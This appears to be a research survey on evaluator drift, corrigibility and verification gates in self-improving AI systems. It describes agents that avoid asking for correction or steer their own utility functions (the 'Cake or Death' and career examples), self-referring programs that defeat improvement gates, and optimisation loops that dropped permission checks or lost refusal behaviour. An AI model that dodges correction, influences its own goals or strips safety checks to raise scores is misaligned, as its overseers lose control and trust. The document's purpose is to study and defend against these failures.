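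Armstrong shows how this happens with a deliberately absurd example called "Cake or Death". An agent thinks it equally likely that the right thing to do is to bake cakes or to kill people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask which is right before it acts. Each cake or death is worth 1 point if it is the right thing to produce. If the agent judges everything by its present 50–50 estimate, the two options are worth

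$$\text{ask: }\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\times1\right)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\times3\right)=1,\qquad \text{don't ask: }\tfrac12\times3=1.5.$$

If the agent heard "cake", it would bake one cake, which its present estimate values at only half a point. That answer looks like a loss to the agent, so it doesn't ask.

The remedy is to score each future by the values the agent would then have good reason to hold. Asking is then worth $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times3=2$, and the agent asks. But this isn't enough if the agent can predict the answer. If it is sure the answer will be "cake", asking is worth 1, while staying officially undecided is still worth 1.5. Armstrong therefore adds a condition called "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the average of the estimates the agent expects to hold later. An agent that is sure it will hear "cake" must already value only cake.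 The condition must also hold given any particular fact, or the agent could still avoid a statement such as "the right option is the harder one". Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that meets the full condition in general.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a small simulation that produced the same behaviour. The agent, playing a child, could collect money, worth 10 points to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor. Each move cost 0.1 points. Asking a parent would settle which career was right, but when both parents were certain to answer "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It kept giving the two careers equal weight and took the money, which scored 4.9 under that weighting. Under the doctor's reward function it scored −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

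### Uncertainty about a goal that stays the same

An agent can be uncertain about its goal even when that goal is fixed. Suppose the factory agent's fixed goal is to build what people want, and it thinks a petrol car is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −2. An electric car is worth 1 point either way. Without asking, it does best by building 10 electric cars, for 10 points. If it asks first, it will build petrol cars half the time and electric cars the other half, for an average of 15 points. It would give up as much as 5 points for the answer, so it values correction as evidence. Hudson describes an earlier model, the Off-Switch Game, in which an agent similarly accepts shutdown because the request is evidence that the person wants it to shut down.

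Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the function it learns depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't alter. In their example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what the message is, but if it is told to maximise whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time, it can write the message itself. The designer can prevent this by specifying the message that would have been there if nobody had switched the agent on.

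This approach also has a fixed utility function, at a deeper level, and people may get that one wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine designers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to express dissatisfaction if something goes wrong. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about how to satisfy people, but not about the designers' mistaken rule for what counts as evidence. Armstrong and colleagues also accept that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to steer it. Preventing this means settling a great deal in advance, which brings back the risk of permanent mistakes. Holtman suggests combining the approaches, with an agent that learns from feedback in normal use and a separate safety layer for emergencies.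 That seems sensible, since the layer doesn't depend on the learning rule being right.

### Telling authorised revision from drift

Whether a change to a utility function is an authorised revision depends on who decides, when they decide, and whether the agent can influence the decision. The automated replacement of evaluators between rounds can meet these conditions if people approve the replacement rule in advance and the agent can't affect how it applies. Other cases differ:

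| Change | Who decides | When | Can the agent influence it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People upload a new payload | Authorised people | At a recorded time they choose | No | Authorised revision |
| People delay an upload after lobbying | Authorised people | Later than they had planned | Yes | Compromised revision |
| Human raters gradually become stricter | Nobody | At no definite time | Possibly, through its outputs | Drift |
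| A chess program resets its own function | The agent | Whenever it finds the command | Yes | Tampering |

Requiring permission does not by itself stop an agent from choosing its own utility function, as the career example shows. Suppose the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". Both parents have the authority to answer, but by choosing which one to ask, the child chooses its own utility function. A company could create the same problem by authorising two managers who disagree, and could prevent it by naming in advance the manager whose answer counts.

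Testers could check for influence by comparing how likely each change is when the agent behaves differently. If people would upload a new function 90% of the time when the agent simply builds cars and 40% of the time when it lobbies, their decision depends on what the agent does. But equal odds don't prove that the agent has no influence. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss determines which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is supposed to try to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to receive the opposite goal. It still has a 50% chance of wanting white to win, but now it always wants its own side to lose, which is much easier to achieve.

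For self-improving systems, Pu and colleagues also require reviewers to be able to find out what changed and why, and to reverse the change. A system that can edit its audit records or rollback procedure could undermine these checks even if people had approved each earlier change. Authorisation also doesn't guarantee a wise decision. If the people in Holtman's example switch back to petrol cars despite the climate risk, the agent won't stop them. Hudson warns that the people who control the official channel could use it to serve private interests, so access to it needs its own rules.

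### What correction shares with a fixed test

An agent that accepts correction can still work under a fixed utility function during a test. Holtman's payload utility function stays the same until an authorised person replaces it, just as an evaluator stays the same until a round ends. In both cases, only one standard applies at a time, and the system must not choose it.

Testers can usually wait until a round ends to correct the utility function. If the function rewards something dangerous, they should change it or stop the system immediately, and rescore the old and new versions afterwards. For this they need a separate score that excludes the compensation, because the balancing term keeps a compensated agent's own total the same whether or not people change the function.

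## Whether a fixed evaluator keeps tracking the true goal

Researchers who fix the evaluator permanently and those who revise it between rounds agree that a comparison needs one standard, but they disagree about how long to keep it. How long it should be kept depends on whether updates that raise the proxy score also raise the true score. Moser and colleagues prove several limits on what an automated gate can guarantee about this. In one of their examples, the evaluator never changes, yet every update it accepts makes the system worse.

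### A program that is good only if the gate rejects it

Moser and colleagues treat an agent as a program whose true score is 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A gate receives the current program and a candidate replacement, and must always decide whether to accept the candidate. Theorem 1 states that no such gate can be both sound and complete, meaning that it accepts a candidate exactly when the candidate's true score is higher than the current program's.

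Suppose someone had built one. Let the current program output 0, so that its true score is 0, and consider a candidate that works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on the current program and on itself.
2. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts this candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1 and would have been an improvement, so the gate is wrong either way. The candidate needs its own code to carry out step 1, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

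The same argument works for any true score that depends only on what a program does, provided that at least one possible behaviour scores higher than another.

Theorem 2 shows that an easier task is also impossible. A searcher receives a list of proposals and only has to return one improvement whenever the list contains any. It may even read the code that generates the list. But the list could consist of a single self-referring candidate followed by copies of the current program. If the searcher picks the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is not an improvement. Otherwise, the candidate outputs 1, and the searcher has missed the only improvement on the list.

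Theorem 1 is close to Rice's theorem, which rules out any procedure that can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) had already applied Rice's theorem to self-improvement. Moser and colleagues add a concrete candidate that defeats the gate by using the gate's own decision.

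### Hidden, random and changing gates

The proof builds the bad candidate from the gate's code, so a proposer that can't see the code can't build the candidate that way. But the candidate still exists, so the gate fails on at least one possible proposal. Hiding the code only makes the failure harder to find, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate by watching which proposals it accepts.

Hiding the evaluator's code can still be worthwhile. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) compared three program-search set-ups with and without access to that code. On a signal-processing benchmark, access to the fixed test cases could inflate the score and reduce performance on new kinds of signal. On a circle-packing task, access changed the score by less than 1%, because the evaluator scores the one arrangement the task asks for. Hiding the code seems to matter most when the test cases are a sample from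 a larger set of problems.

Randomness doesn't restore the guarantee either. Suppose a gate flips three coins before each decision and is wrong at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could run the gate on all eight possible sequences of flips and accept the candidate if the gate accepts it in at least half of them. That program would always be right without flipping coins, which Theorem 1 rules out. The same method works for more flips, because a gate that always stops can produce only finitely many sequences.

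A gate that stores earlier proposals may respond differently each time, but for each state of its memory, some candidate defeats it. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because it isn't a purely automatic procedure, though the person can still judge wrongly.

### What a proof requirement leaves out

A gate can easily be made sound by rejecting every candidate, or complete by accepting every candidate. A more useful sound gate, like the Gödel machine's, accepts a candidate only with a proof that it is better. If the proof system proves only true statements, this gate accepts only changes that raise the true score. But it rejects infinitely many real improvements.

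Suppose the current program searches for a counterexample to some mathematical conjecture and outputs 1 if it finds one, while the candidate outputs 1 without searching. The candidate is an improvement exactly when the conjecture is true, so the gate can't accept it until the conjecture is proved. Running the candidate confirms that it scores 1, but no amount of running the current program can show that it will search forever.

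More generally, a computer could list every improvement the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs in order. No computer can list every true improvement, because it would have to recognise every program that never outputs 1. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, someone could add them to the list of accepted ones and get a complete list, which is impossible. The gate must therefore miss infinitely many, though we can't tell from this argument whether anyone would want them.

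### What time limits restore

In practice, test programs stop a task after a time limit, and developers consider a finite number of proposals. Theorem 3 shows that a guarantee is possible under these conditions. Suppose each program may run for up to $T$ steps, the searcher considers at most $B$ proposals, and the generator has limited time to produce each one. The searcher can then run each proposal within the step limit and return the first that scores higher than the current program. It returns only improvements, and it will find one if the generator finishes in time and proposes one.

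The self-referring candidate no longer works. To find out the searcher's decision, it would have to repeat the searcher's whole calculation, which takes more than $T$ steps. It runs out of time and scores 0.

However, "improvement" now means a higher score within the time limit $T$, so a program that gives the right answer at step $T+1$ counts as a failure. The theorem guarantees that accepted changes raise the proxy score, but they may not raise the true score.

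### Three accepted updates that make a system worse

Proposition 2 shows how far apart the two scores can move. Take six tasks and a time limit of 60 seconds. The true score counts the tasks that a program eventually solves, while the proxy score counts those it solves within the limit. On each task, a program either answers correctly at once, waits until just after the limit and then answers correctly, or gives a wrong answer:

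| Version | Solves at once | Solves after the limit | Gets wrong | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial program | None | Tasks 1–6 | None | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | Task 1 | Tasks 2–5 | Task 6 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | Tasks 1–2 | Tasks 3–4 | Tasks 5–6 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | Tasks 1–3 | None | Tasks 4–6 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow task fast and breaks another slow task. The gate registers the gain but not the loss, because it already counted the broken task as a failure. It applies its rule correctly all three times. None of the programs inspects or changes the gate, and the proposer needs no information about it. With $2k$ tasks, the same pattern lasts for $k$ updates, while the proxy score rises from 0 to $k$ and the true score falls from $2k$ to $k$.

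To detect the problem, the tester has to compare the latest version with the initial one under a longer time limit. Checking the proxy against the true score on the latest version wouldn't reveal it, because the gap between the two scores shrinks from 6 to 4, 2 and finally 0. By the end, the proxy matches the true score exactly, even though the system has lost half its ability.

Moser and colleagues chose the programs to make their point. The proposition shows that a perfect gate for the proxy can allow such a decline, but not how often one would happen. Most real proposers would sometimes speed up one task without breaking another.

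Limits of this kind do distort real measurements, and they can also make an improvement look like a loss. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on answers from a much larger one. The small model picked up the larger one's wordy style, and a fixed length limit cut off 65.3% of its answers, up from 16.5%. Its score on 1,163 mathematics problems of medium difficulty fell from 55.0% to 54.6%, and the method appeared to destroy more abilities than any other they tested on that set. But the model's accuracy rose on the answers it finished, and in three other runs the same method raised its score on competition problems by 13 to 16 points. A gate with that length limit could have rejected a real improvement.

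### Lost permission checks

The closest experimental counterpart to Proposition 2 involves safety checks rather than time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, began with programs that correctly checked for permission before every protected action. They asked language models to reduce the programs' running costs over 12 generations while following all the rules. Checks were expensive (asking a user for consent cost 12 units, for example), so a program could save a lot by reusing an earlier answer.

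In each generation, a model proposed two edits, and a gate tested them along with the current program. For the first three generations, the gate used four of eight test categories: ordinary requests, repeated requests, refusals, and requests outside the permitted scope. The other four covered changes to a permission, its transfer to something else, boundary values, and the order of events. The researchers also ran hidden tests from all eight categories, but the results of these tests never affected which program the loop kept.

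By the third generation, programs for the user-consent tasks cost 70.6% less to run, but only 15.3% of the 72 programs avoided unauthorised actions on the hidden tests. The models' instructions included the full rules throughout. The gate favoured cheaper programs and couldn't detect that many had become cheaper by dropping necessary checks.

From generation 4 the gate used all eight categories. The table gives the results after generation 12, alongside those of a gate that used all eight from the start:

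| Gate and instruction | Unsafe consent programs | Fully correct programs, all tasks | Cost saved, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four categories at first, models asked to cut costs | 48 of 72 | 193 of 288 | 60.9% |
| Four categories at first, models asked for clearer code | 30 of 72 | 244 of 288 | 33.1% |
| All eight categories from the start | 0 of 72 | 288 of 288 | 43.4% |

The narrower gate's extra 17.5 points of savings came with 95 programs that broke the rules or failed to do permitted work. Pressure to cut costs explains only part of this, because many consent programs became unsafe even when the researchers told the models not to reduce costs. With the wider gate, most of the savings were possible without any loss of correctness.

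Adding the missing tests at generation 4 came too late for many programs. When the current program and both edits failed, the loop kept the current program. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of this rule by giving two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 42 unsafe programs each to repair. In 14 cases, the gate rejected the current program and both edits. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the original program made all 14 safe. The gate's soundness doesn't help here, because rejecting a bad edit doesn't repair a program that is already unsafe.

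The missing tests may matter less when a better model does the editing. The main study used three weaker models. In a smaller study that also started with the narrow gate, GPT-5.6 Sol never produced an unsafe program in 24 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced one in 14 of 24 runs, although only one of those runs ended with an unsafe program.

But even a complete set of tests can become incomplete when the rules change. In another experiment, models optimised programs under the full tests for four generations. The researchers then introduced a new way for a permission to lapse, such as when someone withdraws an earlier permission it depended on. Of the 24 programs GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 took unauthorised actions. All the original programs stayed correct because they asked for permission every time.

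Because the loop still relied on old scores, it kept selecting the same unsafe program through iteration 100 in 22 of 48 longer searches, even though its archive contained a correct one. When the researchers retested the stored programs under the new rules and let the search continue, all 48 searches ended with programs that passed the updated tests, and 43 were fully correct on independently generated tests.

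### Other losses under fixed tests

Other self-improving agents have become less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models on coding problems that the models generated themselves. Over 200 training steps, the models' answers to a benchmark of harmful requests gradually became less safe. The training problems tested coding but not refusals, so a model could get better at them while becoming less cautious.

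In a separate experiment, they had a coding agent store strategies from its earlier work. With these strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%. The agent only added to its memory and had no gate for choosing between competing versions, so selection by a biased evaluator can't be the only cause of such losses.

A search can also overfit to the particular cases in a fixed test. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that coding agents had selected by their scores on public tests. It rescored the first and last selected programs on private tests for 30 combinations of search system and problem. From the first program to the last, both scores rose in nine combinations, while in another nine the public score rose but the private score fell. Six of those nine private scores fell by at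 most 69 points on a competition rating scale, but the other three fell by 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. On the problem where one system's private score fell by 1,610 points, another system's rose by 1,606, so the test alone doesn't determine the outcome.

A fixed evaluator may track the true goal less well as the proxy score nears its maximum. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports on searches for programs that analyse genetic data. The final programs had almost perfect proxy scores but did poorly on real data, where some produced no results. Programs from the middle of the same searches did better. This is a reason to stop before the proxy score reaches its maximum, though a developer needs outside data to know when.

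An average can also hide losses. Xu and colleagues trained a model on its own correct solutions, and its mean accuracy on the 1,163 problems rose by 5.6 points. It gained 149 problems but lost 106 that it had usually solved before. Comparable repeated tests of an unchanged model showed a median of only eight apparent losses, so chance explains few of the 106. A user who depended on one of the lost abilities would have been worse off.

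Ordinary software tests let many mistakes through. In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 470 edits to a coding agent's own program, 217 of which changed its behaviour in ways they shouldn't have. The project's existing tests rejected 25.3% of these faulty edits and none of the harmless ones. The researchers also built a program that writes small but thorough sets of tests, which rejected 59.9% of the faulty edits and 4.0% of the harmless ones.

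Security repairs have the same problem. In *SecProbe* (2026), a security expert judged eight of 100 repairs incomplete even though they had passed the tests. The true number may be higher, because the expert reviewed only repairs on which two AI judges disagreed strongly.

### Worst cases and ordinary practice

Theorems 1 and 2 are worst-case results. They rule out a gate that is right about every possible program, including programs that can run forever and base their behaviour on the gate's decision. A coding agent whose tests have time limits and that considers 100 proposals falls under Theorem 3 instead. Even without such limits, the theorems wouldn't stop a system from improving. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that theoretical limits of this kind restrict self-improvement without ruling it out.

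A proof-based gate misses infinitely many improvements, but this limit is also theoretical. The shortage of proofs about how language models behave matters more in practice.

Proposition 2 matters more for ordinary loops because it requires only a time limit and a series of unlucky updates. The experiments add evidence that similar losses occur, sometimes often. Their percentages shouldn't be applied to other systems, because the permission tasks made unsafe shortcuts unusually rewarding and many programs started with redundant checks. The main condition for such a loss does carry over, namely that a change saves resources or raises the score by giving up something the evaluator doesn't measure.

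### Checking with a larger budget

Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the time limit fixed for routine tests and occasionally running a test with a longer one. In the six-task example, a long enough limit would give the four versions their true scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3. The tester could then go back to the initial program, if someone had kept it. If a routine test takes one hour and a long one takes ten, a long test after every 20 updates adds 50% to the testing time. A long test after every 100 updates adds only 10%, but a decline can continue five times as long before anyone notices.

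*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a project that worked much this way. An AI system ran about 45 local tests a day but received at most two results a day from the official grader. It used the official results to improve its local test, and scores from a revised version correlated with the official ones at 0.79. The revised test was good enough to guide the search, but its scores left more than a third of the variation in official scores unexplained.

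A program can also fail to finish within a longer test's time limit. If the proposer learns when the long tests take place, it may adapt to them. Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly the true score could then fall.

More time doesn't help if the evaluator has no test for permissions. The evaluator has to cover more kinds of behaviour, which also costs money. In Zhang and colleagues' main study, when each new version handled only one batch of work, running every test from the start cost more than the edits saved. With 100 batches per version, the total cost including tests was 62.8% of what the original programs would have cost.

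How the evaluator combines the new tests with its other scores also matters. If it adds a permission score to scores for speed and accuracy, a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a broken rule. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) therefore makes permission a separate requirement, so a candidate that breaks a permission rule fails whatever its other scores. Gong and colleagues likewise recommend including security checks in selection itself, so that the loop rejects an unsafe shortcut before later versions can inherit it.

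## Telling evaluator drift from improvement

Researchers also disagree about whether a developer can keep changing the evaluator and still track progress. Old and new scores are on different scales once the evaluator changes, but four checks can help a developer compare versions. The developer has to prepare all four in advance, since nobody can add a control item after a round has ended.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
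|---|---|---|
| Score saved versions with the old and new evaluators | How far the change of evaluator moved the scores | Which evaluator is closer to the true goal |
| Repeat the same control item in every round | A general shift in the raters' standards | A shift that affects the control and the new items differently |
| Hold back reference tasks that never guide selection | Gains that exist only on the tasks used for selection | Errors that the reference grader shares with the loop's evaluator |
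| Log the evaluator's version with every score | When a declared change took place | Undeclared changes, and the size of any effect |

### Scoring saved versions again

Gong and colleagues recommend measuring evaluator drift by scoring one saved system with successive versions of the evaluator under the same conditions. To measure change in the system, they recommend scoring successive systems with one reference evaluator, as in the earlier score decomposition, and keeping the environment the same.

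The tester also needs to know how much scores vary when the evaluator and the work it scores stay the same. When Zhang and Yang replaced one Qwen judge with the next version, 37% of the top selection changed. Only about 12 percentage points of that were beyond the change they saw when a single version scored everything twice.

Zhang and Yang divide judge updates into three classes according to what the tester should do next. If the new judge moves all scores by a similar amount, the tester can calibrate by converting old scores to the new scale. If the new judge changes the order of the proposals, no conversion will work, because two proposals with the same old score may now have different ones. The tester then has to rescore everything or keep the old judge. If the new judge gives almost everything the same score, as the Mistral judge did, the tester shouldn't use it. They estimate that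 about 200 judge calls on a small reference set are enough to tell which class an update belongs to.

The average score can hide a change in how a judge ranks proposals. Across a pool of 220 proposals, a new Gemma judge was on average only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor, which could be chance. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. The reference set can also misstate the size of a shift. It put the Gemma shift at 0.30 standard deviations, nearly three times the pool figure. When Zhang and Yang later compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the reference set understated the shift, giving 0.45 standard deviations compared with 0.73 on the pool.

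When an update mostly changes how severely a judge marks, a small check against human marks corrects much of the drift. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the marks of the same essays by an average of 133 points out of 1,000. If a school had changed judges between two equally good year groups, the second group would have appeared much worse. Calibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays removed this false decline on average, leaving a typical error of about 7 points.

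Marking 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the study's five version changes reliably. The fifth, a shift of only 19 points, needed about 100 essays to make the standard error small enough. If the difference between the two versions' marks has a standard deviation of 47 points across essays, the low end of what the study found, the standard error is $47/\sqrt{20}\approx 10.5$ points with 20 essays and 4.7 points with 100. A 19-point shift is therefore less than two standard errors with 20 essays and about four with 100.

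Rescoring is impossible if the old evaluator no longer exists. During the essay study, the provider cut off access to one of the 12 judges. Human panels have the same problem, because last year's panel cannot judge this year's system by the standards it used then.

### One control idea, rated twice

With human raters, a tester can repeat an item instead of bringing back the old evaluator. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tried this with 63 researchers at Duke University. In each of two waves, typically about three weeks apart, every participant rated six AI-generated research ideas and one control idea adapted from a published paper in a related field. The control was the same in both waves, but participants weren't told in advance that an idea would be repeated. They gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight more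 specific scales, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

Between the waves, the experimenters tuned an LLM evaluator to the first set of human ratings and used it to pick the AI ideas for the second wave. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher overall than the first ones, but the score of the control idea, which hadn't changed, rose by 0.44 points. Without the control, the tuning would have looked like a modest success.

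The correction subtracts each person's change on the control from the same person's change on the AI ideas. If $A_{i1}$ and $A_{i2}$ are participant $i$'s average ratings of the AI ideas in the two waves, and $C_{i1}$ and $C_{i2}$ the ratings of the control, the corrected change is

$$D_i=(A_{i2}-A_{i1})-(C_{i2}-C_{i1}).$$

If a participant raises their score for the AI ideas from 5 to 5.5 and their score for the control from 7 to 8, the corrected change is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. The average corrected change across all participants was $-0.156$, with a 95% confidence interval from $-0.766$ to $0.454$. The data are therefore compatible with a small real improvement, no change, or a decline.

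The control's own rise was not statistically significant either (interval $-0.12$ to $1.01$, $p=0.121$), so the study doesn't establish that the scientists became more generous, despite its title. It gives better evidence that individual ratings are unstable. A participant's score for the same idea had to change by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that their opinion had changed.

This instability also makes the correction imprecise. One rating has a typical error of 1.585 points, so the difference between two has an error of $1.585\sqrt2\approx 2.24$, and averaging over 63 people reduces it to 0.28. The observed rise of 0.44 is only about 1.6 times that. Four control ideas per person would halve the error to 0.14 if the errors were independent, and a rise of the same size would then be hard to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues used a single control because the survey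 already took 20 to 30 minutes, but they recommend using more.

The subtraction also assumes that a participant's standards shift equally for the control and the AI ideas. Familiarity could break this assumption, since people may like an idea better the second time they read it. On average, nearly three of the six AI ideas appeared in both waves, so familiarity could have affected some of them too. When the experimenters left out the repeated AI ideas, the raw gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain was 0.12, again indistinguishable from zero. They also asked a separate group of 24 people to rate seven ideas twice. Those ratings rose by 0.13 points, but the interval extended to 0.51, so familiarity could still explain the control's entire rise.

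### Reviewers who overlap

Organisations often change who does the rating, and a stricter new rater can make the system appear to have got worse. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) reports this problem with Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches on nine groups of criteria, such as delays, sound quality and the structure of the conversation. Reviewer A scored part of every batch, while reviewer B joined in late May and scored roughly half of each later batch.

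The method treats a batch's average as the sum of three parts:

$$\bar y_t=\theta_t+\sum_r s_{rt}\gamma_r+\text{noise}.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the quality of the agent in batch $t$, $\gamma_r$ is the severity of reviewer $r$, and $s_{rt}$ is the share of the batch that reviewer $r$ scored. Both reviewers judge the same agent within a batch, so a persistent difference between their averages reflects a difference in severity. The analyst can estimate this difference and remove its effect from the scores, which leaves the change in the agent.

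Suppose rater A scores every recording in April and the average is 80. By July the agent has improved by 4 points, and A and rater B each score half the recordings. A's scores average 84, while B, who is 10 points stricter, averages 74. The overall average is 79, so the agent appears to have got slightly worse.

Something close to this happened at micro1. B scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than A. The raw scores were flat from March to August, but after adjustment for who gave them, they rose by 0.53 standard deviations. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, show a similar upward trend. Who scored a recording predicted its score far better than which batch it came from.

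No single correction would have worked for all nine groups of criteria. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A about delays but about as strict on whether the video froze, presumably because a frozen picture leaves less room for judgment. B was more lenient about critical failures, reporting them in 2.0% of interviews compared with 5.0% for A. The overall gap in severity also ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches, so treating severity as constant is only an approximation.

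If the reviewers had become more generous together, the method would have counted this as improvement in the agent. Zhang and Esposito therefore looked for evidence that didn't come from the reviewers. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month between May and September, relative to complaints about other technical problems. This supports the direction of the trend but not its size, because the mix of applicants also changed, and some applicants may be more willing to complain than others.

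They also apply the lesson to LLM judges, writing that "a judge version is a rater." Before retiring a judge, a developer could have the old and new versions both score part of several rounds to check whether the difference between them is stable.

### An alarm for a changed judge

Checking a judge only at planned updates would miss unannounced changes. Li describes a continuous monitor in which the current judge regularly scores an answer from a fixed set that people have already scored. The product under test can't affect these answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

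The monitor decides when to raise an alarm by placing imaginary bets that the gap has moved. It starts with one unit of money, and after each check it multiplies the total by

$$1+\lambda(q_0-g),$$

where $q_0$ is the judge's usual gap (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), $g$ the latest one and $\lambda$ a stake chosen in advance. This version bets that the judge has become harsher, and a mirror image of it bets the opposite. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five scoring criteria and two directions there are ten such bets, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitor runs. If the judge has changed and each check adds 5%, the total passes 100 after 95 checks.

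Ordinary significance tests do not protect against false alarms when someone repeats them after every new result. In Li's simulations, a standard test produced a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

The size of the human-scored set matters a great deal. Li replaced a Gemini judge with a different Gemini model that was slightly more generous. With 200 reference answers and a check after every fifth item, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 answers and a check after every twentieth item, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A weak monitor can also misattribute a change in the judge to the product. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, the alarm for the product often went off first, and the smaller set-up attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

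Even a good monitor of this kind has limits. It may miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic, because the other topics dilute the signal. If the product and the judge get worse together, it reports only the judge's decline. The human scores may also go out of date.

### Reference tasks that never guide selection

Even when the evaluator hasn't changed, a system's scores may improve only on the tasks the loop used to select versions. To detect this, a developer can hold back a set of tasks and never use their results to choose a version. Among 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, Chen and colleagues found that 60% tested on such tasks. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the figure was 45%.

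The tasks and the grader both need to be independent of the loop. Suppose an LLM judge gives long answers higher scores, and the loop starts producing longer ones. If the same judge grades the held-back tasks, those scores will rise too. Held-back tasks therefore help to show whether a gain carries over to new tasks, but not whether the judge was right to reward it. To check that, the developer needs a different kind of grader, such as people or automatic tests, because even two different LLM judges may share a bias.

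A held-back set also becomes less reliable if its results start to influence decisions, because the loop can then mistake luck for improvement there too. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) defines a "false promotion" as accepting a change whose true gain doesn't exceed a chosen minimum, and develops a method for limiting such errors when a loop keeps reusing one benchmark. Chen and colleagues report that the method reduced the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7% to zero in live experiments. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that even a hidden test needs a separate argument for its validity if a loop uses it repeatedly.

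### Changes that nobody intended as a change of standard

A provider may update a model to cut costs or improve safety without considering the customers who use it as a measuring instrument. Such decisions can quickly affect a study. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked language models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The study began with four models in September 2025. A year later, their providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the service the study had used.

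The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. With identical prompts, its preference for founders from elite universities was about four-fifths as large as before. These models were making decisions, not judging AI systems, but a judge that runs on the same kind of service faces the same risk. The providers Facchini examined gave anywhere from no notice to six months' notice of changes.

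Logging model versions helps to establish what happened. In 2025 the study recorded only which model it had requested, so there is only indirect evidence of which model replied. From 2026 it also recorded the version named in each response. Such a log can show that a provider has sent requests to a successor, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash in October 2026. It won't show a new safety filter or default setting if the version name stays the same, and it doesn't measure how much the scores moved.

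A log is therefore most useful together with control items. In the essay study, every judge marked the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. A developer can also avoid a provider's updates by running a judge with downloadable weights on their own computers and saving its settings.

Neither measure detects the drift *PromptOps* describes, in which the judge stays the same but the cases it receives change. Old control items will keep getting the same scores while the judge makes more and more mistakes on new cases. Detecting this drift requires new cases with trustworthy human scores.

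### Old references and new failures

A reference that stays the same for years makes the first and latest versions comparable, but it can't measure failures its builders didn't foresee. Gong and colleagues point out the opposite danger, that when testers add new tests and find more failures, the system may look less safe although only the tests have changed.

Suppose version 1 of a coding agent fails 10 of 100 old tests, and version 10 fails 6. The developers then add 50 tests of whether the agent respects permissions, and version 10 fails 20 of them. Its overall failure rate is now 26 out of 150, or 17.3%, compared with 10% for version 1 on the old tests. To interpret this, the developers have to run version 1 on the new tests too:

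| | Version 1 | Version 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Old tests | 10 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| New tests, if the fault was always there | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| All tests in that case | 20% | 17.3% |
| New tests, if the fault is recent | 2 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| All tests in that case | 8% | 17.3% |

In the first case the agent has improved slightly, and in the second it has become much worse. The old tests show the same improvement in both cases. Gong and colleagues advise developers to keep earlier references, rescore some of the same saved systems whenever the evaluator changes, and report the number of newly discovered failures separately from the change in risk.

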